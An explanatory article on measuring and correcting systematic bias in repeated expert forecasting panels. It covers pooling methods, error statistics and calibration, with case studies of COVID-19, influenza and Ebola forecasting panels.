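# Systematic Bias in Repeated Expert Forecasting Panels, and How to Correct It

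## What a repeated expert panel produces, and what counts as bias

A repeated expert panel is a group of specialists whom an organiser asks to forecast the same kind of thing at intervals. Each occasion is called a round. Economists in the United States, for example, have answered the Survey of Professional Forecasters every quarter since the end of 1968 (Philadelphia Fed, *Survey of Professional Forecasters Documentation*, 2021). The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, part of the US central bank, has run the survey since 1990. Other panels forecast epidemics, the cost of energy and, more recently, the progress of artificial intelligence. Organisers tend to use experts where data are thin or past data are a poor guide.

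Repeated forecasts from the same panel provide a record of its errors. If the errors are mostly in one direction, an analyst could adjust the next forecast to offset them. For example, if a panel's forecasts have usually been 20% below the outcome, the analyst could multiply its next forecast by 1.25. Whether this helps depends on whether the panel has a lasting tendency to forecast too low or the past errors were an accident of the period measured.

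### One question, from wording to the next round

McAndrew and Reich (2022), in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, describe a panel that went through the whole cycle thirteen times between February and May 2020. They counted as an expert any researcher who had spent a substantial part of a career building or interpreting models of infectious disease. Of the 72 people they approached, 41 took part at least once, and between 15 and 22 answered each week. The questionnaire opened on Monday and closed on Tuesday. Each time, they asked how many confirmed COVID-19 cases the United States would have reported by the end of the week.

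Elicitation means asking people for a number, a range or a probability by a set procedure. In the first eight rounds, each expert gave a smallest, a most likely and a largest count. McAndrew and Reich turned each set of three into a triangular distribution, so answers of 10, 30 and 50 put the most probability near 30 and none above 50. From mid-April, the experts instead spread probabilities over a list of intervals. For some other questions, the organisers switched to percentiles, which are clearer. A 5th percentile means there is a one-in-twenty chance that the truth is lower, whereas "smallest" doesn't specify how likely a lower value is.

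The organisers then combined the answers, published the result and sent it to state and federal health agencies. When the week ended, they looked up the reported count. This is called resolution, the point when the outcome is known and a forecast can be scored. From March 9, the experts also received weekly feedback on their earlier predictions before answering again.

Organisers need to decide in advance how each question will be resolved. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a monthly survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which 339 experts had taken part by the end of the third round. One question concerns the best score an AI model will reach by given dates on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems. The wording specifies whose figures will count, excludes a harder tier of problems then in preparation, and sets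 out what happens if the problems change or turn out to have been in a model's training data. Even careful wording can fail, and the organisers had to drop a question about AI in school classrooms because panelists had read it in opposite ways. Forecasts on a question like that could look biased simply because the experts were answering a different question from the one the organisers scored.

### Median and linear pool

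The simplest way to combine many answers into one is to take the median, which is the middle answer when they are sorted. A single extreme answer hardly changes it.

The linear pool is a weighted average of the experts' whole probability distributions. If Fᵢ(x) is the probability that expert i gives to an outcome of x or less, the pool is F(x) = w₁F₁(x) + … + wₙFₙ(x), where the weights add up to one. McAndrew and Reich gave every expert the same weight. The pool's mean is the weighted average of the experts' means, and its variance is the weighted average of their variances plus the weighted variance of their means around the pool's mean (see the review *Forecast combinations*, 2022). If two equally weighted experts expect 80 and 120 cases, each with a standard deviation of 10, the pool has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of about 22. Its variance is 500, of which 100 comes from the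 experts' own uncertainty and 400 from their disagreement.

Murphy and colleagues' figures show the difference for one question, the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030. The median forecast was 18%. The medians of the experts' own 25th and 75th percentiles were 9% and 28%, while those percentiles of the pooled distribution were 7.3% and 34.6%.

Pooling partly cancels errors in opposite directions, because the mean of the pool lies between an estimate that is too high and one that is too low. It doesn't reduce an error that all the experts share. If every expert is 20 too low, so is the pool. Pooling also widens the range, and *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) shows that when the experts' individual ranges have the right width, the combined range is too wide. Averaging the experts' percentiles instead reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, according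 to *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024). In practice the extra width often helps, because experts' own ranges tend to be too narrow. Falconer, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions*, cite a case in which as few as 65% of experts' 95% intervals contained the true value.

### Four faults

A signed error is the forecast minus the outcome, so it is positive when the forecast is too high and negative when it is too low. For quantities that grow by multiplication, such as epidemic cases, the logarithm of forecast divided by outcome works better because it treats forecasts of half and double the outcome as equally wrong. Systematic bias is error that goes in the same direction on average across rounds. Scatter is how much the experts' answers differ from each other. Overprecision means giving ranges too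 narrow to contain the outcome as often as claimed, and calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur.

The data in the table below are invented. Four panels of three experts each forecast a city's weekly case count for four weeks. Each panel publishes a median, a range that it claims has a 75% chance of containing the count, and a probability that the main hospital will postpone routine surgery that week. The hospital postpones surgery in weeks 2 and 4.

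| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Lowest and highest expert | 75% range | Chance of postponed surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual count | 100 | 120 | 80 | 110 | | | |
| Biased panel | 85 | 100 | 65 | 80 | median ± 2 | median ± 25 | 50% each week |
| Scattered panel | 110 | 125 | 85 | 90 | median ± 40 | median ± 15 | 50% each week |
| Overprecise panel | 110 | 125 | 85 | 90 | median ± 2 | median ± 3 | 50% each week |
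| Miscalibrated panel | 110 | 125 | 85 | 90 | median ± 2 | median ± 15 | 90% each week |

The biased panel's errors are −15, −20, −15 and −30, an average of −20, but it has no other fault. Its experts agree closely, its range is wide enough to contain the count in three weeks out of four despite the bias, and the event it gave a 50% chance happened half the time.

The other panels share a set of medians whose errors (+10, +5, +5, −20) average zero. The scattered panel's experts are far apart, but its published median and range are as good as any other panel's. The count falls outside the overprecise panel's range every week. The miscalibrated panel gave a 90% probability to something that happened half the time. A range is also a probability statement, so overprecision is a kind of poor calibration, but we name it separately because a range that is too narrow and a yes-or-no probability that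 is too high need different corrections. The biased panel's experts agree as closely as any other panel's, so agreement among experts is poor evidence that they are right.

Four rounds would be far too few to establish any of this in real life. It takes roughly a hundred questions to distinguish a forecaster whose "70%" events happen 70% of the time from one whose "70%" events happen 60% of the time, since even with a hundred, chance typically moves the observed share by about five points. McAndrew and Reich suggest that their 90% ranges for weekly cases were perhaps too broad, because the ranges contained the outcome in all thirteen rounds. They may be right, but if the rounds were independent, ranges of exactly the right width would contain all thirteen outcomes about a quarter of the time.

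The same panel also provides contrary evidence. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* examines the 80% range that the panel's organisers released in mid-March 2020 for cases by March 22. The range was 7,061 to 24,180, and the outcome was 33,404. Both findings can hold, because the outer tenths of a pooled distribution can extend far when a few experts give extreme answers. Still, the panel looks too cautious on one range and overprecise on the other.

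### The Brier score

The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, introduced in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). In its common form, it is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, which are coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better and 0 is perfect.

The miscalibrated panel in the table scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 in each week without postponed surgery and (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 in each week with it, an average of 0.41. The panels that gave 50% every week score 0.25. They are calibrated, but their forecasts don't distinguish the bad weeks from the others. A panel that gave 80% in weeks 2 and 4 and 20% in the other two would have scored 0.04.

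Under the Brier score, where lower is better, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes the probability is q and reports p expects a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. For this reason, Murphy and colleagues use the Brier score to award accuracy prizes.

Squaring the errors removes their direction. A panel that had given 10% every week would also have scored 0.41, even though its bias would have run in the opposite direction. A poor Brier score is therefore no evidence of bias in either direction, and tests for bias have to start from signed errors.

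### Next week, a fixed date, and things nobody ever sees

For the weekly case question, every forecast had about the same lead time and every round had a new outcome, so the thirteen rounds gave thirteen comparable errors.

In five rounds between March 16 and May 4, the same experts also forecast how many Americans would have died of COVID-19 by the end of 2020. These are fixed-event forecasts, because the target date stays the same while each round is closer to it. The pooled forecasts ranged from 150,000 to a little over 250,000, all below the reported total of 336,802. The five errors are not independent, though, because there was only one outcome, and whatever made 2020 deadlier than the experts expected affected all of them. Lead time also shrinks from round to round, so a late forecast should be more accurate than an early one even if the panel has learned nothing about forecasting.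 Ganics, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2021), in *From Fixed-event to Fixed-horizon Density Forecasts*, note this problem in the Philadelphia survey, where panelists give probabilities for growth and inflation in the current calendar year and the next. The survey's point forecasts for individual quarters ahead do not have this problem.

Forecasts of advanced AI are a harder case of the same kind. The research group AI Impacts asks AI researchers when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which it calls high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Every round concerns the same date, which is still unknown. Until HLMI arrives, only forecasts that were too early can be shown to be wrong. We know that 2020 was too early, but we cannot yet tell whether 2060 is too early or too late. Counting failures now would therefore make any panel look biased toward early dates,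 whatever its actual bias.

Some questions never resolve. In seven rounds, McAndrew and Reich asked what share of all infections had been confirmed and reported as cases. The pooled medians lay between 6% and 16%. Nobody counted all the infections, so the medians can be compared only with later model estimates, some of which are as low as 0.1% and which have wide uncertainty of their own. A difference between two estimates shows disagreement, which is weaker evidence of bias than a measured error. Where no good data will exist, Murphy and colleagues plan to ask the panel itself, on the resolution date, for its best estimate of the true value. A misperception shared by the whole panel may then affect both the forecast and the "outcome", and partly or wholly vanish from the comparison.

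### Why a run of misses can still be one mistake

A good median forecast should fall below the outcome about half the time, so one low forecast is not evidence of bias. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a summary of its survey of November and December 2025, reports as its first finding that AI benchmark results had outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations. But a single cause can raise results on several benchmarks at once, in which case they are closer to one surprise than to several.

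Four low forecasts in a row would be stronger evidence of bias if the rounds were independent, since an unbiased panel would then have a one in sixteen chance of producing them. Rounds within a single episode usually aren't independent. In the first four COVID-19 rounds, the panel's median forecast of weekly cases was on average 51% below the actual count. An expert who underestimates how fast an epidemic is doubling will forecast too low every week for the same reason, until the expert adjusts or the epidemic changes. Experts who are slow to follow changes would forecast too high once cases start to fall, whereas experts who underestimate epidemics in general would still forecast too low. Both would forecast too low while cases rise, so four weeks of growth cannot show which explanation is right.

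In the remaining nine rounds the average error was 2.5%. Misses in both directions can cancel out in an average, however, and these rounds include the mid-March forecast that went no higher than 24,180. The cause of the improvement is also unclear, because the experts had begun to receive feedback, the answer format changed in April, and the epidemic was no longer growing as it had in early March. Still, an analyst who mistook the early 51% error for a lasting tendency and doubled every later forecast to offset it would have produced forecasts that were, on average, about twice the actual values.

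## Measuring bias once outcomes are known

### Signed and logarithmic errors

To test whether a panel leans one way, an analyst first averages its signed errors. An unbiased panel's average should be near zero, so the analyst compares the average with its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the errors divided by the square root of their number. *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?* (2025) applies this test to a central bank. In the invented table, the biased panel's mean error over four rounds is −20, with a standard error of about 3.5, so the mean is more than five standard errors below zero. This result may overstate the evidence for bias because the calculation assumes independent rounds, and consecutive weeks of one epidemic are seldom independent.

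The mean error also misses systematic errors that cancel out. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, studied the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly forecasts of US deaths from dozens of teams running computer models. In the waves they examined closely, the models generally forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while deaths were falling. These errors could average close to zero over a whole wave, but plotting them in date order would reveal the pattern.

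When a quantity grows by multiples, raw errors also tend to be largest in large places and at epidemic peaks, which then dominate the average. The log error, log(forecast) − log(outcome), largely avoids this. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) shows that a small log error is close in size to the percentage error. For an epidemic that grows exponentially, the log error equals the error in the average growth rate multiplied by the length of the forecast. A one-week forecast of half the actual count has a log error of −0.69, which means the forecaster put the daily growth rate about 0.10 too low.

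Suppose the count a week from now is 1,000. One forecaster puts the daily growth rate 0.10 too low and forecasts 497, while another puts it 0.10 too high and forecasts 2,014. Their raw errors are −503 and +1,014, an average of about +255, which looks like a bias toward high forecasts. Their log errors are −0.7 and +0.7, which average zero. To turn a mean log error into a percentage, the analyst takes its exponential. For example, a mean of −0.22 gives 0.80, so the typical forecast was 20% too low.

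Taking logs also has drawbacks. A forecast of 10 when the outcome is 20 counts as much as a forecast of 10,000 when the outcome is 20,000, and a hospital planner may care only about the second. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so analysts often add 1 to every forecast and outcome before taking logs, which has little effect on counts above about five. When Bosse and colleagues rescored European COVID-19 forecasts this way, the ranking of the models changed. The new scores penalized models more for missing the start of an upswing and less for missing the downturn after a peak.

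### Squared error and the Mincer-Zarnowitz regression

The mean squared error is the sum of two parts:

mean squared error = (mean error)² + variance of the errors

The biased panel's mean squared error is 437.5, of which 400 is squared bias and 37.5 is variance. For the other three invented panels it is 137.5, all of it variance. The biased panel was therefore the least accurate, but adding 20 to each of its forecasts would have made it the most accurate. These figures describe only those four weeks, so they don't show whether adding 20 would help in week 5.

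In *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969) applied this split to business forecasts of the US economy for 1953–63. One group's forecasts of consumer spending averaged $287.6 billion a year, against actual spending of $296.4 billion, and squared bias made up 76% of their mean squared error. The same group's forecasts of spending on plant and equipment averaged $32.0 billion, against actual spending of $32.6 billion, and squared bias made up only 4% of their mean squared error.

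The plant and equipment forecasts had a different regular fault, which Mincer and Zarnowitz measured by fitting a straight line:

outcome = a + b × forecast

If a = 0 and b = 1, the outcome equals the forecast on average at every level. Here a was 13.3 and b was 0.605. On the fitted line, a forecast of $40 billion corresponds to an outcome of $37.5 billion, and a forecast of $25 billion to an outcome of $28.4 billion. The forecasters exaggerated the swings, so their high forecasts were too high and their low forecasts too low. This exaggeration accounted for 44% of the mean squared error. A slope above 1 would have meant that the forecasts understated the swings. The evidence from ten years of data is weak, and the test rejected a = 0 and b = 1 only at the 10% level.

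The conditions a = 0 and b = 1 are together sufficient for an unbiased forecast but not necessary, as *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?* explains, citing Holden and Peel (1990). A forecast can fail the joint test and still be right on average if it is too high at one end of its range and too low at the other. Mincer and Zarnowitz therefore recommend testing the mean error and the slope separately whenever a forecast fails the joint test. Testing a = 0 with b fixed at 1 is the same as testing the mean error.

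A strong trend can make forecasts look better in the regression than they should. For another group's forecasts of consumer spending, the slope was 0.94 for yearly levels but only 0.53 for yearly changes. Spending rose throughout the period, so any sensible forecast of its level was low in early years and high in later ones. Mincer and Zarnowitz attribute part of the difference between the slopes to errors in the data on current spending that the forecasters started from.

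Even good forecasts of change should vary less than actual changes, because they leave out whatever nobody could foresee. This difference alone doesn't show that the forecasts are faulty. The regression is a fairer test because its slope stays at 1 if the forecasts miss only unpredictable events.

The regression is useless for repeated forecasts of a single event. If five rounds all forecast deaths by the end of 2020, the outcome is the same number each time, so the fitted slope is zero however accurate the forecasts were.

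### Calibration curves and interval coverage

For yes-or-no questions, the analyst groups forecasts by their stated probability and plots the share of events in each group that happened. A calibrated panel's points lie near the diagonal, so about 30% of the events it gave a 30% chance happened. If all the points lie above the diagonal, the panel's probabilities were too low. If the points lie above it at low probabilities and below it at high ones, the probabilities were too extreme.

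The direction of the bias is meaningful only if "yes" means the same kind of outcome in every question. A panel that underestimates the growth of wind power will give too low a probability to "Will capacity exceed 100 gigawatts?" and too high a probability to "Will capacity stay below 100 gigawatts?" If there are equal numbers of both kinds of question, the bias can disappear from the curve. The analyst needs to recode the answers so that "yes" always means more wind power.

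A more informative forecast can even look worse on a calibration curve. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of forecasting, for each of a hundred cardinals, whether he will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated. One who gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the rest looks worse, because 20% of the "10%" events happened. The second forecast is more useful, and its squared errors add up to 0.85, compared with 0.99 for the first.

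Interval coverage is the share of outcomes that fall within the stated ranges. The Forecast Hub organisers' ensemble combined all the eligible models. Its 95% ranges contained the outcome 90% of the time, and its 50% ranges contained it 53% of the time. For one individual model, the figures were 31% and 9%. To test coverage, the analyst counts the misses and calculates how often chance would produce at least that many if the ranges were correct. With twenty independent rounds and correct 90% ranges, two misses are expected, and five or more would occur about 4% of the time.

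Coverage alone doesn't distinguish bias from overprecision. Outcomes should fall above and below a correct 90% range about equally often, so five outcomes above the range and none below suggest that the forecasts are too low, while misses on both sides suggest that the ranges are too narrow. Very wide ranges can also hide a bias. In the Louisiana and Michigan waves that Cramer and colleagues examined, the ensemble's forecasts were first too low and then too high, but its 95% ranges were so wide that they still contained the outcome at least 95% of the time.

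### Comparison with a simple rule

A large error may mean that the panel did badly or that the quantity was hard to forecast. To tell which, analysts compare the panel's error with that of a simple rule on the same questions. One rule, "no change", repeats the latest value. Another, "the trend continues", extends the latest movement. If deaths rose from 100 to 120, it gives 140 by adding the same amount or 144 by adding the same percentage. During steady growth, "no change" is always too low. "The trend continues" does better, but it overshoots at the peak.

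The Forecast Hub's baseline was a version of "no change". Its median was last week's reported deaths, and the width of its ranges was based on past weekly changes. Cramer and colleagues compared 28 models, including this baseline, over 79 weeks from April 2020 to October 2021. They used a score that penalises both wide ranges and outcomes outside them. Eighteen of the 28 models beat the baseline, and the ensemble's error was 39% lower than the baseline's. In an earlier draft covering 23 models, they had reported that only half beat the baseline.

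Lead time also matters. Only 11 models beat the baseline one week ahead, compared with 19 four weeks ahead. Deaths seldom change much in a week, so last week's figure is hard to improve on, but they change more over a month, so a good model has more to anticipate.

The choice of rule can matter even more. *Mind the Baseline* tried ten types of baseline on forecasts collected by COVID-19 and influenza hubs. For influenza, the share of models that beat the baseline ranged from 10% to 93% depending on the baseline used. An analyst could make almost any panel look good or bad by picking the rule afterwards, so it is better to fix the rule in advance or report results for several.

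Mincer and Zarnowitz compared forecasters with a more careful extrapolation of past values. They divided the forecasts' mean squared error by the extrapolation's, so a ratio above 1 means the forecasters did worse. For the consumer spending forecasts that had averaged $8.8 billion too low, the ratio was 2.9. After a straight-line correction to both the forecasts and the extrapolation, it fell to 0.38. These forecasters apparently knew a good deal that the past figures didn't contain, but their bias hid this in the original comparison. Mincer and Zarnowitz estimated and scored the correction on the same eleven years, however, so it looks better than it would have on new forecasts.

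### Why 48 questions can count as three

All these tests become more convincing as the number of forecasts grows, but only if the errors are reasonably independent. Suppose n errors each have variance σ², and every pair has correlation r. The variance of their average is

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

If m independent errors would give an average with the same variance, σ²/m, then

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

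This m is the effective number of questions. With 48 questions and r = 0.3, it is 48/15.1, or about 3.2. The true standard error is then 3.9 times what the usual formula gives, so a mean error that seemed to be four standard errors from zero is only about one. Adding more questions of the same kind would hardly reduce the standard error, because m can never exceed 1/r, which is 3.3 here.

Answers are correlated when one event affects many of them. Paleka and colleagues give the example of questions asked in September 2024 about American politics and economics in 2025. Many of the answers depended on who won the presidential election, so a forecaster who guessed the winner could look skilled on dozens of questions. The researchers recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, varying both the forecast dates and the outcome dates, so that a single election doesn't influence all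 the results.

Errors tend to be much more correlated within an episode, such as one epidemic wave or one recession, than between episodes. If the 48 questions came from six unrelated episodes of eight questions each, with r = 0.3 within an episode, each episode would count as 2.6 independent questions and the whole record as about 15. A simple and cautious approach is to average the errors within each episode and treat the six averages as the data. The Forecast Hub evaluation covered 556,050 individual predictions but only a few national waves, and Cramer and colleagues warn that errors correlated across places and weeks make rigorous comparison difficult.

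The same problem weakens an older result from Mincer and Zarnowitz. They counted 64 forecasts of years in which the US economy grew, and 43 of them underestimated the growth. They gave a probability of 0.004 that chance alone would produce so many, but they treated the forecasts as independent, when eight groups had made them all for the same few years. If there were eight years with eight forecasts each, and forecasts for the same year had a correlation of 0.5, the 64 would be equivalent to about 14 independent forecasts. The same proportion of underestimates would then be nine or ten out of 14. Chance alone would produce at least nine 21% of the time and at least ten 9% of the time.

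The analyst therefore needs another episode, rather than more questions about the same one, to tell a lasting bias from a chance error specific to that period.

### Revised data, selected questions and forecasts that change the outcome

Official figures often change after their first release. If a panel forecasts inflation of 2.0%, the first estimate is 2.2% and the revised figure is 1.8%, the forecast was too low against the first estimate but too high against the revised figure. Mincer and Zarnowitz scored forecasts against first estimates. Many later economists use revised data, which are closer to the truth but may reflect changes in definition that no forecaster could have known about. The safest approach is to repeat the analysis on both. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* similarly scored its forecasts against two separate sets of case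 and death counts, and the overall results were much the same.

The choice of questions can make an unbiased panel look biased. Paleka and colleagues point out that questions written afterwards from news reports favour events that happened, since newspapers seldom report that something didn't happen unless people expected it to. This makes the panel's probabilities look too low. Questions with distant deadlines can have the same effect. Suppose a panel gives a 30% chance to each of a hundred events happening by 2036, and ten have happened so far. Those ten are the only questions with known answers, and every answer is "yes", so the panel appears to have been 70 percentage points too low. Once the other ninety are resolved, 30% may turn out to have been right or even too high. Paleka and colleagues advise scoring only questions for which every possible answer could already have been confirmed.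 This also matters for forecasts of AI milestones that nobody has reached.

Even without such errors, a record may come mostly from one subject. In one set of 6,402 questions that Paleka and colleagues examined, 3,220 came from a single database of armed conflicts. A bias measured on that set would be weak evidence of bias in forecasts of interest rates or drug approvals. Brier scores from different sets are also hard to compare, because a forecaster can get a better (lower) score on an easier set without being more skilled. Someone who knows only how often each kind of event occurs can expect a score of 0.25 on events with a 50% chance and 0.0475 on events with a 5% chance.

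Forecasts can also change what they predict. If a central bank's staff forecast high inflation, the bank may respond by raising interest rates, which brings inflation down and makes the forecast look too high. *Forecasting with Feedback* (Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu, 2023) shows that even forecasters who expect this reaction and want only to minimise squared error may do best with a biased forecast.

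A simplified version of their model shows why. Suppose inflation would be 6% without any action and the target is 2%. For each point by which the forecast exceeds the target, the bank's response lowers inflation by an uncertain amount that averages one point, with a standard deviation of half a point. A forecast of 4% is unbiased, because the bank then lowers inflation by two points on average, to 4%. A higher forecast prompts a larger response, which makes the outcome less predictable. A forecast of 3.88% leads to average inflation of 4.12%, so it is biased downward, but its expected squared error is 0.94, compared with 1.00 for the unbiased forecast. Asking these forecasters to remove the bias would make their forecasts less accurate.

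Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu show that the US Federal Reserve staff's inflation forecasts erred in the same direction for long periods before the direction reversed. The regression slope also fell from around 1 in the late 1980s to below zero in the mid-2000s. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu don't claim that the bank's reactions are the only explanation for bias in real forecasts. Whatever the cause, a correction based on one of these periods could have made the next period's forecasts worse.

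## What repeated panels got wrong in epidemics

Outbreak forecasts can be checked quickly, and several research teams have scored people's forecasts weekly or monthly. The errors usually had a clear direction, but not always the same one. It could depend on whether the outbreak was growing or shrinking, how large an event the question described, or who was answering.

### Thirteen surveys at the start of COVID-19

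McAndrew and Reich's 41 experts began forecasting the course of a new disease during its first weeks in the United States. The thirteen surveys contained 73 questions, 48 of which had measurable outcomes. The weekly case forecasts were on average 51% too low in the first four surveys but slightly too high in the other nine.

The weekly feedback that began on March 9 is one possible reason for the improvement, but the dates fit poorly. The fourth survey ran on March 9 and 10, according to McAndrew and Reich's data repository, *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 outbreak*, so the four bad rounds probably include one with feedback. The fifth survey, a week later, also went badly. Its range for March 22 ended far below the outcome. The pool's 80% range for March 29 was 10,500 to 81,500, according to *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19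 pandemic?*, by Gabriel Recchia and two colleagues. The outcome was 139,061, higher than the largest value 15 of the 18 experts had thought possible.

Slower growth explains more of the improvement. The experts were forecasting the running total of cases, which more than quadrupled between March 22 and March 29, a growth rate of about 0.20 a day. Suppose a panel always expects half the actual growth rate. Its forecast for a week ahead will be 50% too low when the rate is 0.20 a day, but only 7% too low when the rate is 0.02. The percentage error could have shrunk greatly even if the experts had learned nothing. But this habit alone would not make the average error positive, so something else must have changed too.

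Better testing data may also have helped. Reported cases included only infections found by testing, so they rose faster than infections while laboratories expanded their capacity. The panel's early March estimates of total infections were 100 to 1,000 times lower than most estimates modellers made a year later. By the end of April, the gap was much smaller. Experts who thought few infections were undetected would have been surprised when laboratories began to find more. Computer models at the time gave similarly low estimates, and the experts may have relied on them.

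The surveys can't separate these causes. To measure the effect of feedback, the organisers would have had to withhold it from a randomly chosen half of the panel.

The panel's forecasts of deaths stayed too low for longer. Its five central forecasts for the end of 2020 were between about 25% and 55% below the reported total. But in mid-March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died, the panel's pooled forecast gave about a 45% chance of more than 250,000 deaths. The panel was much less optimistic than a computer model that the federal government used later that month, which predicted 81,000 deaths.

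McAndrew and Reich also asked for forecasts of cases in three states several weeks ahead, under looser and tighter restrictions. Judging by the reported errors, the forecasts for the policy closer to what each state did were 18% too low in Georgia, 23% too low in Texas and 5% too high in Washington. These errors are small for epidemic forecasts made that far ahead, although McAndrew and Reich had to judge afterwards which policy was the closer match.

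All thirteen of the pool's 90% ranges for the case total contained the outcome. If the rounds were independent, correct ranges would do this about a quarter of the time (0.9¹³), ranges that contained 99% of outcomes would do it 88% of the time, and ranges that contained only 80% would do it 5.5% of the time. The ranges were therefore unlikely to be much too narrow, but the result is weak evidence that they were too wide.

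McAndrew and Reich also tried giving more weight to experts who had forecast well. This did not significantly improve the pool, because the experts' performance varied from survey to survey. The equally weighted pool already ranked in the top half of all forecasts on 36 of 44 questions. Reweighting can do little about an error that nearly all the experts share. For March 29, only three experts had given any probability to a count as high as the actual one.

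### Before and after a peak

The US panel forecast a running total of cases, which never falls, so its answers could not show what happens to forecasts when an epidemic shrinks. Two later studies used weekly new cases, which rise and fall.

Bosse, Abbott and colleagues collected forecasts one to four weeks ahead for 21 weeks from October 2020 (*Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, 2022). Of the 32 participants, 17 called themselves experts, but the typical pooled forecast combined predictions from only six people. In Germany, the pooled forecasts of cases were too low throughout October, too high after cases peaked in November, and too low when cases rose again in December.

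The same pattern appeared in Britain the following summer. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2024) reports forecasts made by 90 people over thirteen weeks from May 24, 2021. The crowd predicted too few cases as the Delta variant spread. Cases peaked on July 17, and for the next three weeks the forecasts were far too high. When cases began rising again, the forecasts were slightly too low.

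Computer models made much the same errors. In both studies, Bosse and colleagues compared the crowd with an ensemble of models from a public forecasting hub. The British ensemble included the crowd's forecast as one of about nine members, so some similarity was inevitable. For Germany and Poland, however, they recalculated the ensemble without the crowd's forecast, and its predictions were still too low in October and too high after the November peak. The crowd adjusted faster than the ensemble, perhaps because people knew about the partial lockdown Germany had announced on November 2.

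Forecasters seem to follow the recent trend while expecting it to weaken, so their forecasts are too low while growth continues and too high when it suddenly ends. A model that continued the latest exponential growth captured the German rises slightly better than the crowd did, but it overshot further after the November peak.

The crowd's ranges were too narrow in both studies. In Germany and Poland, its 90% ranges contained 55% of case outcomes two weeks ahead and 38% four weeks ahead. In Britain, they contained nine of thirteen outcomes two weeks ahead. Well-calibrated ranges would contain that few about 3% of the time if the weeks were independent, which they probably weren't. The US panel's ranges contained thirteen outcomes, and the difference may partly reflect how the forecasts were combined. McAndrew and Reich used a linear pool, while Bosse and colleagues combined percentiles, which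 usually gives narrower ranges.

Death forecasts fit the pattern less neatly. In Germany and Poland, the crowd tended to forecast too many deaths overall. In Britain, forecasters expected deaths to fall after cases peaked in July, but deaths kept rising, and from mid-August the forecasts were too low. Case forecasts had also been too low during rises, but the probable reason here was that forecasters relied on case numbers after vaccination, growing immunity and a younger mix of patients had weakened the link between cases and deaths.

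Influenza returns every winter, so forecasters know roughly what to expect. In *A human judgment approach to epidemiological forecasting*, Farrow, Brooks and colleagues (2017) asked volunteers each week to draw a curve predicting the percentage of patients with flu-like symptoms for the rest of the season, for the United States and ten regions. Forty-eight people took part in 2014–15 and 23 in 2015–16. The median prediction was within 10% of the outcome just under half the time for one week ahead and about a quarter of the time for four weeks ahead. Forecasts were least accurate for the weeks around the peak.

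Farrow and colleagues measured how large the errors were, not whether predictions were too high or too low, but the direction is clear in one of their cases. Influenza came unusually late in 2015–16, and the volunteers predicted the rise too early. About ten weeks before the peak, their predictions for several regions were more than 50% too high. The screen where they drew their predictions showed the curves of past seasons, which Farrow and colleagues believe pulled predictions towards a typical year. Before a rise, then, people can predict too high if they expect a familiar epidemic on its usual schedule, or too low if they face an unfamiliar one, as the US panel did in February 2020.

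Farrow and colleagues also tested weights based on past accuracy and found a small gain that was not statistically significant. Weighting was difficult partly because health authorities kept revising the data. For one region, they first reported a figure of 6.2% for a week in January 2015, but their final figure was 5.0%. An analyst who weights forecasters during the season may therefore reward them for matching a number that later changes.

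### Two cases or twenty

Asking experts about events of several sizes can reveal that they overestimate the probability of some and underestimate that of others. Munday, Rosello and colleagues (2025) did this in *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time*, holding 40 interviews with 15 experts during the last months of the 2018–20 outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Eight of the experts worked for the World Health Organization. For each of several health zones, an expert placed 20 chips, each worth 5% probability, on ranges of case numbers for the following month. Munday and colleagues converted the chip placements into probabilities of at least 2, 6, 10 and 20 cases.

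They measured bias with what they call the hazard gap:

hazard gap = Σpᵢ − Σoᵢ

Here, pᵢ is the probability that zone i reaches the threshold, and oᵢ is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The first sum is the number of zones the forecaster expects to reach the threshold, and the second is the number that did. A positive gap means the probabilities were too high overall.

For December 2019, the experts on average gave Mabalako an 82% chance of reaching two cases and Mandima a 72% chance. Mabalako had 38 cases and Mandima had none. The gap for these two zones together is 0.82 + 0.72 − 1 = +0.54. In January, Beni had 22 cases, although the experts had given it no chance of reaching 20. This lowered January's gap at the 20-case threshold by 1.

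Over the whole study, the experts gave too much probability to two or more cases and too little to twenty or more. Munday and colleagues found this pattern in 12 of the 15 experts. They suggest that the experts were over-cautious about the virus reaching new places but confident that responders would contain it quickly. In effect, the experts expected too many small clusters, when most zones had no cases and a few had many. Raising all the probabilities would have improved the forecasts for twenty or more cases but worsened those for two or more.

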